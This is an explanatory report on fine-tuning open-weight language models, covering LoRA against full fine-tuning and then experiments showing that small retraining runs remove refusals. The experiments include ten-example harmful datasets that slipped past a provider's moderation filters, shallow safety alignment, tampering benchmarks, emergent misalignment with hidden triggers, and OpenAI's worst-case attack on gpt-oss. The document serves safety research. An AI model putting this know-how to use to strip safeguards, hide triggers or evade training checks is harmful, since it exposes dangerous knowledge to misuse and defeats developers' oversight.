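L = (G + A · p⁻ᵅ) · f⁻ᵝ + E

L is the loss after fine-tuning, p is the number of pretraining tokens, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results, with different values of α and β from before. As p grows, the term with A shrinks toward zero but G remains, so beyond some point more pretraining hardly helps, and only more fine-tuning data will lower the loss. The formulas also differ for large fine-tuning datasets. In this one, pretraining has the same effect as multiplying the fine-tuning data by a factor that stays the same however much data there is, whereas in the 2021 formula that factor shrinks as the dataset grows.

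### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Both experiments suggest that a model can learn a lot from a small training run, but neither tested LoRA. Thinking Machines Lab tested it in 2025 by training Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with ranks from 1 to 512 and comparing them with full fine-tuning. The lab used Tulu 3, a dataset for instruction following, and OpenThoughts3, a dataset of worked reasoning. Because LoRA and full fine-tuning need different learning rates, the lab tried a range of rates for every combination and kept the best results. It compared losses because test scores are noisier.

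High-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning and reached about the same loss. Low-rank adapters followed the same curve at first, but then their loss fell more slowly, apparently because they had run out of capacity. This happened sooner at lower ranks. On a model with 1 billion weights, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other, which the lab thinks may be random variation.

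Whether LoRA matched full fine-tuning also depended on which matrices had adapters. Besides its attention matrices, each layer of a language model has larger matrices that process each token separately. An adapter with 250 million weights on the attention matrices alone did worse than one with 240 million on the larger matrices. On 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA also fell further behind as batches grew, and a higher rank didn't help. This is a minor problem for someone retraining at home, since both methods did best with small batches, which also save memory.

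Thinking Machines Lab explains why a rank-1 adapter is enough for reinforcement learning by comparing the information in the training data with the adapter's capacity. In supervised fine-tuning, each token of a model answer carries roughly one bit of information, whereas in reinforcement learning the score for a whole answer counts as one bit, however long the answer is. The 320,000 answers in the lab's maths experiment therefore provided at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million weights. Earlier research suggests that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, so this adapter has room for almost 20 times as much information as the run could provide.

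The lab repeated the comparison with a Qwen3 model and a larger set of harder problems. Training progressed almost identically at every rank and with full fine-tuning, and in each case the model began to write longer answers, backtracking and checking its results. The bit count is only an upper limit, because a model that never produces a right answer gets the same score every time and learns nothing. This kind of training therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally.

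Thinking Machines Lab says it wants to make fine-tuning widely accessible, so independent checks of its findings are useful. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* also found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning, in a small test with a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) compared the two methods on an image network with 300 million weights. LoRA scored 0.679 and full fine-tuning 0.698, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated runs. On a smaller network the average scores were almost identical, but the uncertainty was ±0.15, so there could still be a sizeable difference.

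### Where LoRA falls behind

An earlier comparison had come out less favourably for LoRA. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama 2 7B on programming and mathematics. Some runs used up to 20 billion tokens of raw code or web pages, and others used much smaller sets of questions with answers. They too searched for the best learning rate for each method. The table gives the share of test problems that the models solved at their best, with LoRA at rank 256:

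| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Raw code, up to 20 billion tokens | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Mathematical web pages, up to 20 billion tokens | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Programming questions and answers, 73 million tokens | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Maths questions and answers, 103 million tokens | 63.4% | 64.2% |

Most of this agrees with Thinking Machines Lab's results. A rank-256 adapter on this model has about 640 million weights and could store about 1.3 billion bits. At one bit per token, 20 billion tokens contain about 15 times that, so LoRA should do worse than full fine-tuning on raw text. It did about as well as full fine-tuning on the smaller datasets, which were within the adapter's capacity.

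The results at lower ranks are harder to explain. On the programming questions, rank 16 reached 35.8% and rank 64 reached 41.7% after four passes. The rank-64 adapter had room for about 320 million bits, more than four times what the dataset contains, so a lack of capacity can't explain the gap. The choice of measure may be part of the explanation. Biderman and colleagues counted programs that passed tests, which one wrong token can make a program fail, while Thinking Machines Lab compared average loss over all tokens. The lab says it can't yet predict exactly where adapters stop matching full retraining.

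A high rank is the safer choice for programming, and Biderman and colleagues recommend 256. The clinic can probably use a lower rank. Biderman and colleagues found that even low ranks matched full fine-tuning on Tülu 2, a broad mix of conversations and everyday language tasks, and letters to patients are more like that mix than like Python.

Some early reports of parity with full fine-tuning deserve less trust. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a finding that such reports used the same examples to choose the best version of a model and to score it, and rarely tested whether differences were statistically significant. The paper also cites a comparison on more than 100 tasks in which LoRA averaged 1.96 points below full fine-tuning, though on a small, older model.

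In *LoFT*, Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues (2025) attribute part of LoRA's shortfall to the way it updates weights. LoRA changes its two matrices, A and B, in the same step, so the change in their product includes a term that full fine-tuning doesn't have. Adam's running averages cause another problem, because they combine gradients from earlier steps, when A and B had different values. LoFT updates one matrix at a time and adjusts the averages to fit the current values. It uses up to 26% more memory than LoRA.

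On eight tests of common sense, LoFT at rank 16 beat LoRA at the same rank by 0.7 points on Llama 3 8B and by 11.8 points on Llama 2 7B. The larger gain is suspicious. The Llama 2 model trained with LoRA scored worse than its predecessor and got 50% on a set of yes-or-no questions, so that run probably went wrong. Tastan and colleagues also show LoFT closely tracking full fine-tuning on an artificial problem, where plain LoRA lagged. In that test, however, they gave every method the learning rate that suited full fine-tuning, which is usually about ten times too low for LoRA. The gain on Llama 3 is more believable, and it supports Thinking Machines Lab's view that LoRA comes close to full fine-tuning when its settings are right.

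### Equal scores with different weights

Two models can score equally well on a new task and still differ in other ways. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the weight matrices that the two methods produce. A matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others, and they examined the ten strongest directions in each. These were nearly unchanged after full fine-tuning, but after LoRA some were new and almost unrelated to anything in the original matrix, which they call "intruder dimensions".

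They then tested whether the new directions did any harm. In a Llama 2 model trained on maths, they reduced the strongest new direction in each matrix to 30% of its size. Accuracy on the maths task fell by 0.1%, while the damage to the model's general language ability fell by a third. Weakening original directions of similar strength made the damage worse. The new directions therefore seem to cause forgetting, and the maths skill hardly depends on their size.

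This is compatible with Thinking Machines Lab's findings, because the lab measured how well models learned the new task and Shuttleworth and colleagues measured what happened to everything else. Settings can also change the side effects without changing the task score. When Shuttleworth and colleagues kept the scaling constant α at 8 instead of setting it to twice the rank, the models forgot more but were just as accurate on the new task, so a clinic that tests only the letters would miss the extra forgetting.

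### A thousand worked solutions

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on a small dataset of 1,000 difficult questions, each with a long chain of reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. Full fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 graphics cards, or about seven card-hours. This takes more hardware than a gaming PC has, but anyone can rent such cards.

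The original model solved 8 of the 30 problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, and the retrained model, s1-32B, solved 15. Retraining also raised the score on a set of doctoral-level science questions from 49.0% to 56.6%. In a further test, whenever s1-32B was about to stop reasoning while answering, a program blocked the stop and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to find its own mistakes. With this method, it solved 17 of the competition problems and scored 59.6% on the science questions.

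*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the ability to reason was already "latent in pretrained weights" and that training on a thousand examples drew it out. A thousand examples seem far too few to teach mathematics, and other details also support this conclusion. Muennighoff and colleagues graded only 53.6% of the worked solutions as correct, so the model can't have benefited mainly from learning right answers. Training on all 59,000 questions they had collected brought no substantial gain over the chosen 1,000. The pretraining data for the Qwen2.5 models also included material that improved their mathematics, which is why Thinking Machines Lab used Llama for its first reinforcement learning tests.

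But the examples did more than bring out a skill the model already had. Muennighoff and colleagues had removed every question that the original model could already solve, and choosing examples at random, or by length or variety alone, gave much worse results. When they let the original model answer each problem up to 64 times and took its most common answer, it still scored below s1-32B. A majority vote can miss a right answer that the model finds only occasionally, so this doesn't prove the ability was absent. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples scored 72.6% on the competition, compared with 56.7% for s1-32B.

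The small dataset seems to have taught the model to reason at length and check its work, which let it use mathematics it already knew. A better test of this explanation would be to give the same 1,000 examples to a model pretrained on little mathematics. If the explanation is right, that model would gain much less, and what a small local run can achieve depends heavily on the starting model, including when the purpose is harmful.

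### Phones and microcontrollers

Training even a tiny adapter requires keeping the whole frozen model in memory. A language model with 1 billion weights takes about 0.5 GB at 4 bits each, so it fits on a modern phone with room for an adapter and short texts. Three passes over 1,000 of the clinic's pairs would take 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. If the phone sustained 1 trillion FLOP per second, a fiftieth of the speed assumed for the gaming card, the run would take under two hours. Heat and limited battery life would probably make it take longer.

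Microcontrollers, the small chips in sensors and household appliances, usually have less than a megabyte of working memory. The 207 numbers that RoBERTa-Large needed for its sentence task would take less than a kilobyte, but the frozen model would take about 180 MB even at 4 bits per weight. These chips can therefore retrain only very small networks, such as one that recognises a few spoken commands.

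### New knowledge and old skills

Suppose the clinic wanted its model to absorb a medical library of 20 billion tokens. Even with LoRA, one pass would take the gaming card about five months. Full fine-tuning takes less computing than LoRA to add a large body of knowledge, for those who have enough memory to run it. In experiments by Biderman and colleagues, LoRA needed 20 billion tokens of raw code to reach roughly the score that full fine-tuning reached with 4 billion. LoRA saves a third of the computing per token, but with five times as many tokens it used more than three times as much in total.

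Retraining also damages skills that the new data don't exercise. Biderman and colleagues tested this with questions about common sense and school science. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5% and the LoRA model 61.7%. After training on the maths questions, their averages were almost the same, at 55.9% and 56.7%. LoRA forgets less partly because it learns less, but Shuttleworth and colleagues found less forgetting with LoRA even when both methods had learned the new task equally well.

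LoRA's advantage disappeared when a model learned six tasks in a row, with the adapter merged into the weights after each one. The LoRA models then lost their earlier skills faster than the fully fine-tuned model, and low ranks did worst, because every task added its own intruder dimensions. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports a substantial drop in old skills after even a single round of ordinary LoRA training. Its remedy, penalising changes that would harm those skills, reduced the loss by about 4 percentage points, but stronger penalties made the model learn the new task more slowly or less well.

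The clinic can avoid much of this by keeping a separate adapter for each task and never merging them. The original weights stay frozen, so switching an adapter off brings back everything the model could do before.

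## Experiments on what retraining does to safety training

Retraining can damage a model's old skills, including refusing harmful requests, since data such as the clinic's letters never call for a refusal. In experiments since 2023, researchers retraining models have removed refusals on purpose, weakened them by accident, and changed how the models behave on subjects the training didn't cover.

### Ten examples, or a hundred

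In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tried to train two models to stop refusing harmful requests, giving each 10, 50 or 100 examples of such requests paired with answers that complied. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for customers to retrain GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosted, and themselves retrained the chat version of Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta.

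The test used 330 other harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4, a stronger model, graded the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

| Training examples | Harmful answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo (hosted) | Harmful answers, Llama 2 7B (open weights) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
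| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20 at OpenAI's price for hosted retraining. That price isn't a direct measure of what local retraining costs, but local runs of this size also cost little, since a hundred examples of 500 tokens each would take the clinic's gaming card about half a minute per pass.

Ten examples can't teach a model much about fraud or malware, and none of the test requests appeared in the training data. Most of the knowledge in the models' answers must have come from earlier training, and the small dataset drew it out, as the thousand worked solutions did in the s1 experiment.

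The hosted run also tested what a developer can do when it controls the training. OpenAI's checks stopped none of the 100 harmful examples. GPT-4 rated all of them as harmful when asked, so a stricter check could have caught them. But a different set of ten examples passed every filter that Qi and colleagues tried, GPT-4 included, and still raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful answers from 0% to 87.3%. (They told OpenAI about the results before publishing.)

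Adding refusals to the training data worked better than filtering. Mixing 100 examples of refusals with the 100 harmful examples reduced harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%. A company that hosts the training can add refusals to every customer's data, but someone who retrains a model locally to misuse it will leave them out.

Some edits to a model's weights remove refusals without any training at all.

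### Why the gap grows with model size

A model that has stopped refusing can only give away what it knows. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, therefore measured knowledge and refusals together. They work at FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, and they retrained Llama models of five sizes, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. They scored each model before and after:

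effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of right answers on a multiple-choice test of biology that could be relevant to weapons. The questions are mostly harmless, so models rarely refuse them. In case one does, the test scores whichever of the four options the model gives the highest probability, not its written answer. Compliance is the share of questions the model answers from a set of 283 openly dangerous ones about biological weapons. The safety gap is the difference between the scores before and after retraining.

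Accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and retraining hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while retrained ones complied with up to 95%. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% for both the smallest and largest models, the smallest model's score would rise from 0.03 to 0.52 and the largest model's from 0.04 to 0.81. The increase would be about 0.5 for the smallest model and about 0.77 for the largest, although both would refuse equally often.

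The gap grows because larger models pick up more knowledge in pretraining. Safety training then pushes compliance close to zero at nearly every size but leaves the knowledge in place, so removing the refusals exposes more in a larger model. The growth is even larger after correcting for guessing, which alone would get 25% of the questions right. With that correction, the smallest model knows about 40% of the answers and the largest about 80%.

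A developer that tests only the finished model won't see any of this, because the score stays near zero as long as the model keeps refusing. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Even before retraining, though, Llama 3.3 70B complied with far more dangerous requests than the other models in its family.

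Another model rated the retrained models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals'. The loss was smaller in larger models, which is one more reason to expect the gap to grow, though the score doesn't include this loss.

The score is a rough proxy because multiplying accuracy by compliance assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous open questions as on harmless multiple-choice ones. Writing out a working procedure is harder than picking one of four options, so the score probably overstates the danger, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge it might. It is more useful for comparing models of different sizes than for judging how dangerous any of them is. The researchers found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, but they tested only these two families.

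### Losing refusals by accident

The clinic may weaken its model's refusals without meaning to. In their 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues also trained both models on popular collections of harmless instructions and answers. With one collection, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama 2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. With another, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 4.5% to 23.9%, and Llama 2's from 0.6% to 12.1%. More aggressive training settings generally weakened refusals further. Refusals concerning malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened most.

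These collections covered all kinds of everyday requests, whereas the clinic has one narrow task. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested three narrow tasks on Llama 2 and on Gemma 7B, an open-weight model from Google:

| Harmless training task | Harmful answers, Llama 2 7B | Harmful answers, Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.8% |
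| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 2.8% |
| School maths | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Of the three tasks, summarising conversations is the most similar to the clinic's letters. It did the most damage to Llama 2's safety training and almost none to Gemma's. So the clinic can't predict how training will affect its model's refusals just from knowing that its data are harmless. It would have to test the refusals before and after training.

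The 2023 paper suggests that the new training may overwrite the safety training, as it does with other skills. It also suggests that being helpful may conflict with refusing, since a dataset in which every request gets a helpful answer also teaches a model to answer every request. Mixing in refusals helped here too, but only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 31.8% to 19.7% with 500 refusals, and was 22.1% with 1,000.

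Weaker refusals matter little while only the clinic's doctors use the model to write letters, but they matter more if the clinic puts it on a public website or shares it with people who assume it still refuses what the original refused.

### The first few words of an answer

Ten examples can undo much of a model's safety training, which is surprising because developers use thousands or even millions of examples for it. In 2024, Qi and colleagues proposed that this happens because safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer and has little effect on later ones. They call this shallow safety alignment.

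A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(remaining tokens, given the first)

Suppose that, before safety training, a model begins a harmful answer half the time. If safety training cuts this to 0.1% and changes nothing else, harmful answers become 500 times less likely, and the model will pass most tests. But all of its protection comes from rarely beginning a harmful answer, so retraining only has to raise that probability to undo it.

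Several of their results support this. The safety-trained Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers gave the version without safety training the opening words of a refusal and let it continue, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. Pretraining had evidently made the model likely to continue a refusal once it had started, so a developer can get most of the visible safety just by making those openings likely.

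They also compared the two versions token by token on a set of harmful answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the probability the safety-trained model gives to v as the next token, q(v) is the probability from the model without safety training, and the sum is over all possible tokens. D is zero when both models give every token the same probability. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that.

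This pattern probably comes from how developers do safety training. The example answers people write for it don't start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to refuse immediately almost never writes the later part of a harmful answer, so the training has nothing there to penalise.

Retraining on harmful examples changed the same early tokens most. Llama 2's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and to 87.9% after six.

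In the most direct test, Qi and colleagues changed the loss to keep the first five tokens of each answer close to their original probabilities, while letting training change later tokens much more freely. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 gave 4.6% harmful answers, compared with 88.9% without the change, and Gemma gave 1.9% instead of 81.6%. The method also prevented most of the accidental damage to safety training. After training on conversation summaries, Llama 2's rate of harmful answers was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and its summaries were nearly as good. The method reduced performance more on school maths, with 37.4% of problems right instead of 41.7%.

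The clinic could use such a loss, and a company that hosts fine-tuning could impose it on every customer. But the loss is part of the training program, which people who retrain a model on their own machines choose themselves.

Making safety training less shallow can reduce the damage from fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When they forced an answer to begin with 40 harmful tokens, this model continued harmfully 4.5% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the original. It also kept more of its refusals after harmless fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke its safety training, though in several cases the damage was smaller than in the original model. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so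 a developer can only hope to make the work burdensome.

The training method also affects how shallow safety training is. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly safety training suppresses each token of a harmful answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, a standard method averaged 3.3 across three models, and a method that trains in stages averaged 9.0. The standard method still had a weak effect that far into an answer.

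*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer and examines the model's activations at that point. The activations contain a clear signal that the text is harmful, and the signal gets stronger as the answer goes on. It is much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer. The model therefore carries information about harm well past the first few words, but that information does not normally stop it from continuing. The first-words explanation seems mostly right about what these models write but too simple as an account of what they represent internally.

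The claim that safety training leaves knowledge in place has more direct support, because Dombrowski and colleagues found almost the same accuracy before and after removing the refusals.

### How current models compare

Most of the results on first words come from two models released in 2023 and 2024. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison of 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, all with 8 billion weights or fewer. Five of the models had extra defences against tampering. The tests covered nine kinds of tampering, seven malicious and two harmless in intent.

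For each combination of model and tampering method, a program tried 40 settings. It kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. An automated grader gave each answer a score between 0 and 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

For every model, at least one kind of tampering produced a score above 0.74. The ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90, so at this size it hardly mattered which company's model an attacker started from.

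The limit on lost ability matters because a model that agrees to every request but gets most answers wrong is not much help to a criminal. Without the limit, the search produced a version of Qwen3-8B that scored as highly harmful but had fallen from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test.

Hossain and colleagues also tampered with base models, which have had pretraining but none of the later training that turns a model into an assistant. If that later training left lasting protection, the assistant versions should score lower after the same tampering. In the Qwen3 family, they scored slightly lower. The 4-billion-weight assistant averaged 0.76 across the malicious kinds of tampering, and its base model averaged 0.84. In the Llama family, the assistants scored higher than the base models, most clearly at 1 billion weights. After tampering, the Llama assistants and base models refused about equally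 often, but the assistants seemed to write better answers to harmful requests, apparently because Meta had trained them to be helpful.

Harmless retraining also raised the scores, but by much less. For the Llama 3 assistant with 8 billion weights, the average was 0.35 after harmless training and 0.85 after malicious tampering. The clinic would probably see less damage than that 0.35 average, because the program picked the most harmful of its 40 attempts and the clinic would pick the one that wrote the best letters.

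Small differences between these scores mean little, because automated graders make mistakes and disagree. A second grader gave the same Llama model an average of 0.76 instead of 0.85 after malicious tampering. The scores also correlated with three other safety tests at only 0.54 to 0.71. A low score doesn't always come from a refusal. Before tampering, the base version of Mistral 7B scored 0.31 and the assistant version scored 0.64, probably because the base model was bad at following instructions of any kind.

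Even with a perfect grader, a harmfulness rate would measure only what a model writes, not the chance that someone uses it to cause harm. A person who wants to cause harm also needs materials and practical skill, and has to notice when convincing instructions are wrong. None of these experiments tested whether people could use the answers.

Most of the evidence also comes from small models. In preliminary runs with one kind of malicious tampering, Hossain and colleagues got 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama 3 70B, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight models in the same families. These results and FAR.AI's for the 405-billion-weight Llama give no reason to think that size protects a model. But neither group tested the open-weight models with around a trillion weights, which probably contain the most knowledge.

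### Narrow training, broad changes

All of these tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, so they would not detect a model that gives harmful answers to innocent questions. Retraining can also cause such answers. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect that the researchers first reported in 2025 and named emergent misalignment. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes and not tell the user about them.

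The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, but the version retrained to write it did so more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's summary of the study (2026). The retrained version also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. These answers included harmful or violent advice and claims that AI should enslave humanity.

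GPT-4o's weights are not public, so this training had to run on OpenAI's servers. But the effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

*Emergent Misalignment*, the first paper, includes a control experiment in which the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The effect did not appear, so insecure code alone is not enough to cause it. In the original examples, the assistant harms a user who doesn't know the code is insecure, while in the control it does what the user asked. According to Nature Asia, Betley and colleagues suggest that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces that type of behaviour, which then spreads to other tasks.

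Misalignment can also stay hidden until a particular trigger is present, as happened when the training examples contained insecure code only alongside that trigger. Qi and colleagues had seen the same pattern with refusals in 2023. One of their retrained versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 4.2% of ordinary harmful requests and to 63.3% of the same requests with a trigger added. If the clinic downloads a model that a stranger has retrained, ordinary tests can't rule out a trigger that only the stranger knows.

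The 20% figure applies to questions selected for the test, so it is not an estimate for everyday use. Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist at the Autonomous University of Madrid, told Science Media Centre Spain that the broad effects occurred "in some cases" (*Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours*). *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that the effect was broad but varied a lot between questions.

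Some of that variation comes from the starting model. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's activations on each test question before the narrow training, and from these they could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also found moderate to high overlap between the directions in which training shifted activations on the training examples and on the unrelated questions. This fits the idea that narrow training strengthens something general, though the result doesn't show what that is.

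The researchers also looked for a simple fix by changing the learning schedule of one run that trained a model on a narrow task. None of the changed versions clearly behaved better outside that task while still learning it equally well.

The first-words explanation doesn't help much to explain emergent misalignment. A model has no reason to refuse an innocent question, so a harmful answer to one can't result from retraining having removed a refusal.

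## Experiments on whether retraining adds dangerous abilities

Removing a model's refusals only exposes abilities it already has. Someone with more money and better data could try to train it to gain new ones. If that works, the danger of an open-weight model depends on the abilities it can gain through retraining as well as those it already has.

The clinic's model might decline to discuss drug doses that it knows, or it might not know them. If it knows them, training it on a few helpful answers would probably get it to share them. If it doesn't, that training would mostly teach it to guess, and the clinic would have to include the doses in the training data.

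A tester can separate the two effects by scoring three versions of a model: the original (S₀), one trained only to stop refusing (S₁), and one also trained on the subject (S₂).

S₂ − S₀ = (S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁)

S₁ − S₀ is the ability that refusals had hidden, and S₂ − S₁ is what the further training added. If a model's score rises from 5% to 60% when it stops refusing, and then to 65% after training on the subject, only 5 of the 60 points gained come from the further training. Even those 5 may not reflect entirely new ability, since training can also draw out a skill the model had but rarely used, as in the s1 experiment.

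### OpenAI's attack on its own model

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release in August 2025. They wanted to know the worst case while OpenAI could still decide not to publish the weights. Other developers had reported how often their released models refused unsafe requests, but Wallace and colleagues thought this missed the main threat, because a determined attacker would retrain the model first.

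The researchers judged the results by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm. In biology, a model reaches the framework's "High" level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. The framework also covers cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The researchers did not retrain gpt-oss for self-improvement, because it was far from the High level in that area and they thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

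The researchers imagined an attacker who has technical skill, good reinforcement learning software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but can't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. $1 million is about 700,000 times the cost of the clinic's two-hour run. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's own training software on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two released sizes.

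The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity. The biology version learned to answer questions using a web browser, with training data that experts had helped build. The cybersecurity version worked at a command line on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which are contest puzzles in which a player finds a hidden piece of text, often by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program.

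The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below High in both subjects. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals. They also tested three open-weight models from Chinese companies without retraining them: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

### What the biology training changed

The table compares the retrained model with o3 and with human experts on the four main biology tests. The expert scores come from the paper and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

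| Test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss and experts | Retrained gpt-oss and o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions about biological threats | about 20% | Above | Below |
| Practical laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two | 1 point above |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Below both | Below |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Below |

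(The model card lists o3 first on the multiple-choice test too. The two documents used slightly different versions of gpt-oss.)

On the open questions about threats, the released model scored about 0% because it always refused, so much of the rise came from removing refusals. The test on published protocols is more informative about new ability because the model never refused those questions, which means refusals were not hiding any ability there. The researchers had also added training data aimed at this skill, and the model still did worse than the median expert.

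Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser. Anyone running an open-weight model can attach a browser, which supplies information without changing what is stored in the model. By their account, then, the training added fairly little biology knowledge to the model.

The retrained gpt-oss was generally the best of the open-weight models, often by a small margin. Even before retraining, gpt-oss was clearly ahead of the other three on the unpublished protocols, but on most of the tests at least one of the three matched or nearly matched it. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

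### Little change in cybersecurity

The original gpt-oss never refused a request in the cybersecurity tests, so any improvement there could not have come from removing refusals. The researchers had kept the professional-level challenges out of the training data. The retrained model's score on them rose by less than the margin of error and ended 3 percentage points below o3's. The researchers also tested the models in five emulated computer networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps. No model completed any of these attacks unaided.

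The researchers also trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger internal model and had it choose the best of several possible next steps, but neither method raised scores by more than four points. Most failures came from general weaknesses: the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches too soon. It didn't try the browser in 74% of attempts, and what it found there helped in only 4%.

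An attacker can also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated how much this would help with a formula for the share of challenges that a model solves at least once in k attempts:

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, where m = kᵅ

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and α is 1 if the attempts are independent and smaller if they tend to fail in the same way. With a p of 10%, the chance of at least one success would reach 75% after 14 independent attempts. If α were 0.5, it would take more than 170. Fitting the formula to gpt-oss's results gave an estimate of 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own machines could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

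### How the scores supported release

OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss relied on two comparisons. First, the retrained model was weaker overall than o3, which was below High, so gpt-oss should be below High too. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed. Second, other open-weight models already had similar biological abilities, so releasing gpt-oss would give attackers little that they couldn't download elsewhere. Wallace and colleagues write that the results "contributed to our decision" to release, and accept that the release may have added a small amount of biological capability.

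The comparison with o3 is weaker evidence than it seems, because o3 itself was close to OpenAI's High threshold. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the study's methods before release. It points out that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The exception was the test on published protocols, so the judgement that o3 was below High seems to have depended heavily on that test. An early version of it had also scored models too high, and OpenAI had to correct it and rerun the models.

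The outside reviewers recommended dropping this test from OpenAI's criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that it gave a unique safety signal and that removing it would leave a major gap. METR asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI first replied that it judges the evidence as a whole. It later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. Without those thresholds, outsiders can't tell how far below High either model was.

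### Could someone else do better?

OpenAI had better training software than most attackers would have, and specialists helped build its data. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were fairly small and their tools basic. They also did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data, and they say doing so might have achieved more than reinforcement learning did.

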